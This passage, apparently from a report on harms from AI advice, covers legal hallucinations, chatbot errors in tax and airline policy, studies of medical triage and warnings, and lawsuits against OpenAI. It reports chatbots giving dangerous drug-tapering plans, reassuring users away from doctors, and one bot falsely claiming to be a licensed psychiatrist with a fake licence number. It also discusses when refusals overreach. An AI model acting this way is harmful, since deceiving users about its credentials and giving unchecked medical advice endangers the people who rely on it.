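Varun Magesh and colleagues tested that promise in *Hallucination-Free?*, published in 2025. They wrote just over 200 questions and set their plan in advance. The set included ordinary research questions, questions about recent changes in the law and questions with a false premise. An answer counted as a hallucination if it stated something false or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if it was a refusal or was correct but lacked valid support.

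The commercial tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% and answered 65% accurately, while Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on about 33% and answered 42% accurately. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17%, but mainly because it gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. GPT-4, which had no legal database to consult, hallucinated on 43%. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites the 17% to 33% range as evidence that commercial legal tools are fallible.

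Looking things up therefore helped, but it did not make the answers safe to use unchecked. If errors were independent, a lawyer who relied on ten answers from a tool with a 17% error rate would have an 84% chance of relying on at least one bad one. The true figure for everyday work is probably lower, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately included questions likely to cause errors. But the errors they found were often harder to spot than those in Mata. When they asked what standard applies to abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI gave one that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. Looking up the citation would have confirmed that the case behind that standard existed.

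The tools have changed since 2024, so their error rates from that year may well be out of date, but errors from such products still reach courts. Vaquill found that 117 of the American decisions involving lawyers name a tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of these name a product sold to lawyers. In *United States v. Farris*, in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies. These cases do not show how common the problem is among the many lawyers who use these products.

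### When laypeople act on the answer

Weidinger and colleagues worried mainly about ordinary people, of whom self-represented litigants are the best-documented group. Without a language model, many of these litigants would have no legal help. They account for about 59% of the American decisions in Charlotin's database.

Courts are usually lenient with self-represented litigants. The database has 30 entries involving them from 14 to 26 January 2026. Fourteen record only a warning, two record a financial penalty or an order to pay costs, and seven record no consequence. The harshest outcome was in *Peters v. Banner Health*, where the plaintiff had used ChatGPT and the recommendation was to dismiss her case permanently.

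It is hard to tell from such records how much a chatbot's advice harmed anyone. In *Polite v. TitleMax*, the court noted that the plaintiff had earlier cited fake cases, but it refused to let him amend his claim because the amendment would have been futile. Some of these litigants had weak claims, and a few may have argued better with a chatbot than they would have alone. The more worrying errors probably never reach a judge. A tenant who wrongly hears that she has no defence may move out, and a worker who gets the wrong deadline may never file a claim.

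Official-looking chatbots can be riskier than general ones because people have more reason to trust them. New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in 2023. In March 2024, Colin Lecher of the news site The Markup reported that its answers included claims that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in the city. This is very close to the 2021 paper's example of a user who breaks the law by following a model's advice, but Lecher did not document any business paying a fine because of the chatbot's answers.

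In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, false advice from a chatbot led to a measurable loss. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Moffatt bought the tickets, but the airline did not give the discount after travel and refused the refund. Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website and, as the tribunal understood its case, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

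Unlike in most of the cases above, the chatbot's answer clearly led to the loss, but it is much less clear that a language model was involved. *Where AI hallucinations are actually hurting people* (2026) presents the case as a story about a chatbot inventing a policy. However, the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. This makes the case poor evidence about language models, though it is still good evidence that people rely on a company's chatbot.

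### Tax and savings

Evidence about financial advice comes mostly from tests. In November 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? published a test of six AI tools on 40 questions about money, law, health and travel. Its experts scored the answers for accuracy, clarity, usefulness and other qualities. Perplexity came first with 71%, ChatGPT scored 64% and Meta AI came last with 55%. These scores combine several qualities, so they do not show the percentage of answers that were correct.

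In one question, Which? asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free British savings account. The allowance was £20,000, and the error was deliberate. ChatGPT and Copilot both missed it and gave advice on investing the full £25,000. Dahl and colleagues found the same weakness in law, where models accepted a false premise.

The likely loss in this case is small. A saver who put in £5,000 too much and earned 4% interest on it would owe at most £40 a year in tax at a 20% rate, and a bank would normally refuse the excess payment. An error about a pension transfer could cost far more, since a transfer can be impossible to reverse.

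Which? also found poor advice that contained no false statement. When asked about tax refunds, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to companies that charge for making a claim, alongside the government's free service. A user who picked one of those companies would get a refund, minus a fee, and might never realise the advice had cost them money. Losses like this are unlikely to appear in a lawsuit or a database. Which? tested the answers but did not follow any savers, so its results don't show how many people have lost money this way.

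## Safeguards and legal responsibility

The model could have protected the woman who took ibuprofen with warfarin by asking about her other medicines, telling her to check its answer or refusing to name a dose. A pharmacist could also have reviewed the advice before she followed it. Developers and courts have tried versions of all these safeguards. Each fails in some cases, and the law then has to determine who pays for the harm.

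### Asking for the missing facts

In a 1975 outpatient study, the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues cite that result in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) and test whether language models also take a history. They gave four scripted conversations to three models, chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. One script opens with a short message about vomiting and possible food poisoning. The patient only later mentions diabetes, a skipped insulin injection and odd breathing, which together suggest diabetic ketoacidosis.

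In 9 of 12 runs, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Most first replies included questions, but several put them in the same message as the advice, where a sick person may not reach them. The researchers then added a short instruction to ask first about whatever would most change the urgency, and to end with a summary the patient could read to a clinician. Early advice fell to 0 of 12 runs, and the number of runs with a structured summary rose from 0 to 10.

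The instruction did less to improve the models' questions. In the vomiting case, only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or regular medicines in its first reply, compared with none without the instruction. The woman with the sore back needed to be asked the same question. The instruction made the least difference when the patient opened with "chest hurt", because the models were already cautious. Models seem to take more care when a patient uses alarming words, even if duller words describe something just as dangerous. Four scripts, each run once per model and condition, are too few to provide an error rate, but they show that a developer can easily make a model ask before it advises.

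With a flowchart, doctors choose the questions instead of the model. In *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot called TriageMD that follows 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association's family guide. One component picks the chart that fits the person's age, sex and main complaint. Another classifies each reply as yes, no or neither, and a third phrases the next question. The system moves down the chart only when the reply is clear, and a clinician can inspect every step.

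TriageMD's first choice of chart was right for about 85% of 2,000 invented opening statements, and it handled 99.1% of 37,200 invented replies acceptably. If a chart took five questions and errors were independent, the system would choose the right chart and follow it without error about 81% of the time. The advice could be right more often than that, since the charts for chest pain and breathlessness, for example, may both end in a call for an ambulance. But language models wrote all the patients' words, and the first choice of chart was right about 80% to 91% of the time, depending on which model wrote them. Real patients could differ more than the models did, and a chart can't correct a patient's wrong answer.

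A Google study provides better evidence from real patients, though for a more modest task. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, gave 802 US adults a chatbot to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Every version of the chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The control version had minimal instructions, while the others followed set steps, from gathering the patient's context to listing questions for the doctor.

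Clinicians who did not know the study's design judged 67.2% of the structured conversations comprehensive, compared with 50.6% of the control ones, and rated safety similarly high in both. Among users who answered a survey, 73.8% felt prepared after a structured conversation and 57.0% after a control one. The gain must have come from the instructions, since the model was the same. However, the clinicians rated only finished conversations, and users left about 42% of conversations unfinished. The clinicians' ratings also did not correlate significantly with the users', so a company can't use satisfied customers as evidence of good advice. The study did not measure anyone's health. One clear advantage of its design over a chatbot that replaces the doctor is that the user is about to see somebody who can correct a mistake.

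### Better sources and warnings

A model can invent an answer even when it has all the facts. Retrieval-augmented generation reduces this, but the legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested still hallucinated on at least one question in six. Retrieval can also fetch the wrong document, as it did when TriageMD picked the wrong chart. Reference documents also contain no facts about the user. An ibuprofen leaflet would give the model a reason to ask about blood thinners, but it would not show that this woman takes one. The most dependable benefit may be the link to the source, which lets users check the answer if they open it.

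Warnings are meant to change how people use an answer, without changing the answer itself. According to Tech Justice Law, the label on Winters's version of ChatGPT read "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." Individual replies can also include warnings, but later replies may omit them. In October 2024, when Winters asked about numbness in his thigh, GPT-4o's reply included advice to consult a healthcare provider. When he asked about a prostate test four months later, the reply included an interpretation of the result and an offer to help with a treatment plan. His lawyers chose these examples, so we can't tell from them how common the pattern is.

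*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fuller warnings work better than a generic label. The study randomly assigned 500 people to see either the usual disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of language models. Some cards dealt specifically with health, and some explained why the models make errors. Everyone then went through the same prepared chatbot conversations about health.

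The cards lowered trust by a little under half a standard deviation, and the health-specific ones lowered it further. They did not make people more confident overall about when to rely on a model, though confidence rose among those who knew more about AI and fell among those who least enjoy analytical thinking. Without the cards, people with the least understanding of language models trusted them most, so the warnings reached at least some of those who needed them. But the experiment measured attitudes, and no participant had to decide whether to act on an answer about their own health.

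Lowering trust also makes people follow fewer right answers, so it doesn't always make them safer. On the invented figures used earlier for the 99% model, a drop in reliance from 80% to 60% would prevent 2,000 harmful acts and 198,000 good ones. A uniform drop in trust therefore helps only if the model is too inaccurate to be worth offering. A useful warning has to make people doubt wrong answers more than right ones, and a message that is always the same is badly suited to that.

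### Refusing to answer

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI announced a usage policy that prohibits people from using ChatGPT to provide medical advice, according to *OpenAI Restricts Use of ChatGPT for Medical Advice*, a summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy. On its face, the policy restricts customers rather than the model. After the announcement, GPT-4o drew up Wan's plan for coming off lamotrigine, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health within three months.

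Winters wants a court to order real refusals. Tech Justice Law asks that ChatGPT be hard-coded to refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment, in a way users could not get around, and that it automatically end a conversation when someone needs immediate medical help. The lawyers allege that OpenAI could already end conversations and did so for copyright requests. They also say the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, left only two topics banned outright when GPT-4o came out.

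Ending the conversation in an emergency seems a mistake unless the last message tells the person to call an ambulance and why. Even then, the person may need to ask what to do while they wait. A filter would also have to recognise the emergency first, and an emergency can look ordinary at the start, as the vomiting script shows.

Blanket refusal does the most harm to people who have no professional to ask. A poll that Zhou and colleagues cite found that 32% of US adults had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information in the past year. Some of them would have had no doctor to call instead, just as some tenants and debtors can't afford a lawyer. By the threshold set out earlier, a model should refuse when its chance of being right is too low for the stakes, which depends on the question. It has good reason to refuse to help someone plan to stop an epilepsy drug without telling the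 prescriber, because the harm would be enormous if the plan went wrong and the person already has a doctor who knows the case. The model could offer to help write to that doctor instead. It has little reason to refuse to explain what a court form means, because the person would probably get no other help.

### Professional oversight

The most cautious design has a doctor supervise the chatbot's conversation with the patient. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 100 patients of a Boston clinic, who described their symptoms to AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if harm seemed possible. Afterwards the physician corrected any errors with the patient, and the clinician who saw the patient received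 the transcript.

The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and among its top three in 75%. Independent evaluators rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly overall as the clinicians', but the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

The results are encouraging for a supervised tool, but the clinic had already screened out emergencies, where ChatGPT Health did badly. The study also excluded mental health complaints and pregnancy, and it had no comparison group. The supervisor stopped none of the 100 conversations, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%, which would affect a great many people if the product had millions of users. The safeguard also saves no doctor's time, because a doctor has to watch the whole chat. If the clinic dropped the live supervisor,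 a patient could act on a bad suggestion in the days before the appointment.

Lawyers are already required to check what they file, and the difficulty is getting them to do it. Florida amended its court rules in 2026 to make filers certify their citations. In federal courts, a lawyer's signature already certifies a reasonable inquiry into the law, and Castel relied on that rule when he penalised Mata's lawyers. A separate certificate is therefore partly a reminder. It also makes it harder for lawyers to claim ignorance, and it can apply to self-represented litigants, who face no professional discipline. It fails when someone signs without checking the citations, as LoDuca did in Mata.

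### Who answers for the loss

A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it, even if software wrote it, and the client may be able to sue for malpractice. A person who asks a chatbot directly has no professional to hold responsible, so the user bears any loss unless the company that provides the chatbot does.

Winters sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. The complaint from Tech Justice Law alleges that GPT-4o is a defective product sold without adequate warnings. Under strict product liability, he would have to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product and that this one was defective, but not that OpenAI was careless. He also claims negligence, which would require him to prove carelessness.

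The claim about unlicensed medicine rests on section 2052 of California's Business and Professions Code, which bars anyone from practising medicine without a valid certificate. Winters's lawyers combine it with a rule of evidence under which the court presumes that a defendant was careless if the defendant broke a safety law, the breach caused the injury, and the law exists to protect people like the plaintiff from that kind of injury. If the presumption applied, OpenAI would have to prove that it took due care.

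Whether OpenAI practised medicine is contestable. California's attorney general advised in January 2025 that only humans can hold a medical licence there, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). That helps Winters, because it means a chatbot can't lawfully practise medicine. But it doesn't settle whether answering health questions counts as practising, and medical websites also describe symptoms and doses. The plaintiffs' best reply is that GPT-4o went well beyond this when it diagnosed a particular man and wrote a dose schedule for a particular woman.

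Wan's parents make the same argument about that schedule in a suit from October 2026, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, brought a third suit. He says ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, and that he went to hospital with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports his allegation that this broke California law. Because he alleges unlicensed advice, the relevant law appears to be section 2052 again.

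OpenAI's defence has been much the same each time. In a case over a fatal overdose, a couple say that ChatGPT told their son he could safely combine kratom with Xanax. OpenAI told CBS News that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that the version he used is no longer available. Withdrawing that version matters if a plaintiff wants a court to change the product. It is a much weaker defence against a claim for damages, since a manufacturer doesn't escape liability for an injury by improving the next model. The disclaimer about medical care is a stronger defence if users saw and understood it, but OpenAI also promotes ChatGPT for health questions.

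All these suits are at an early stage. When Winters filed his, courts had not yet decided whether a chatbot like this is a defective product, a negligent adviser or a misused tool, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*.

### What the plaintiffs must prove about causation

Even if the presumption of carelessness applies, the plaintiffs must still prove causation. In California, they have to show that OpenAI's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the injury. The conduct need not be the only cause, but it generally isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

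Winters can argue either that more movement would probably have prevented the clots or that he would have gone to hospital sooner. The message about his groin came only hours before the emergency, so if he relied on it alone, he would need medical evidence that a few hours made the difference. He can argue for a longer delay based on the earlier weeks of reassurance. A jury could also reduce his damages for his own share of the fault, since people around him were telling him to see a doctor.

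For Wan the problem is a death that can also happen to people who take their medicine. Some arithmetic shows what her parents need. If stopping the drug multiplied her risk of sudden death by R, the probability that stopping it caused the death is

1 − 1/R

which passes 50% once R is above 2. If the risk tripled, the probability would be about 67%. Her parents would therefore need expert evidence that coming off lamotrigine at that speed at least doubled the risk for someone who still had seizures. They must also show that she would have stayed on the drug without ChatGPT's plan. Her many expressions of concern suggest that a firm objection might have stopped her.

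In their failure-to-warn claim, Winters's lawyers argue that adequate warnings would have made him sceptical enough to avoid the harm. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives this some support, because detailed warnings lowered trust. But its participants had just read the cards, whereas Winters had spent about a year talking to GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't show whether warnings would have had the same effect on him.

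Faulty advice from a chatbot can harm people other than the person who asked for it. In March 2026 an insurer sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois, alleging that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by giving a woman faulty legal advice, according to *OpenAI Practices Law Without A License, Insurer Alleges* (Berg, 2026). A litigant can normally recover costs only from the other side or its lawyer. If the insurer wins, litigants could also recover costs from the company behind the chatbot.

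### Rules on false licences and medical devices

California's AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, also bars AI systems from using terms, in advertising or in operation, that suggest a licensed human clinician is giving the advice, such as "M.D." or "Dr." (Hooper Lundy, 2025). Winters's complaint cites this law too, but it fits his case badly because it took effect almost six months after his injury and ChatGPT does not claim to be a person. His lawyers argue that ChatGPT's confident tone and knowledge of his history implied a licence, but that reading would greatly broaden a rule about titles.

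The rule fits a Pennsylvania case much better, though that state is relying on its older Medical Practice Act. According to Law360, a chatbot named Emilie, on a site run by Character Technologies, told a state investigator that it was a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number. The company replied that characters on its site are fictional. McDermott's *Character flaw* calls the suit the first enforcement action to accuse a chatbot of practising medicine without authority. Such rules address only a small part of the problem, because a chatbot can disclose that it is software and still give fatal advice about a drug.

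More rules may follow. The Federation of State Medical Boards set up a group in May 2026 to draft model guidelines on AI in medicine, and the Trump administration has signalled that it wants a uniform federal framework (Cooley, 2026).

Medical device law could apply to the advice itself. In the United States, software can count as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can then require evidence of safety. Congress exempted some software that supports professionals who can review the reasons for its recommendations, but that exemption does not cover tools for patients. An FDA advisory committee has been considering whether generative AI tools for mental health are devices, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*.

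Because the test depends on intended use, a company has good reason to say that its chatbot supports medical care and does not diagnose. Florida's attorney general disputes that description of ChatGPT in a June 2026 suit under the state's consumer protection law, alleging that OpenAI promoted it in a way that made people think it could diagnose medical conditions. Proving this would also weaken any argument that ChatGPT falls outside medical device law.
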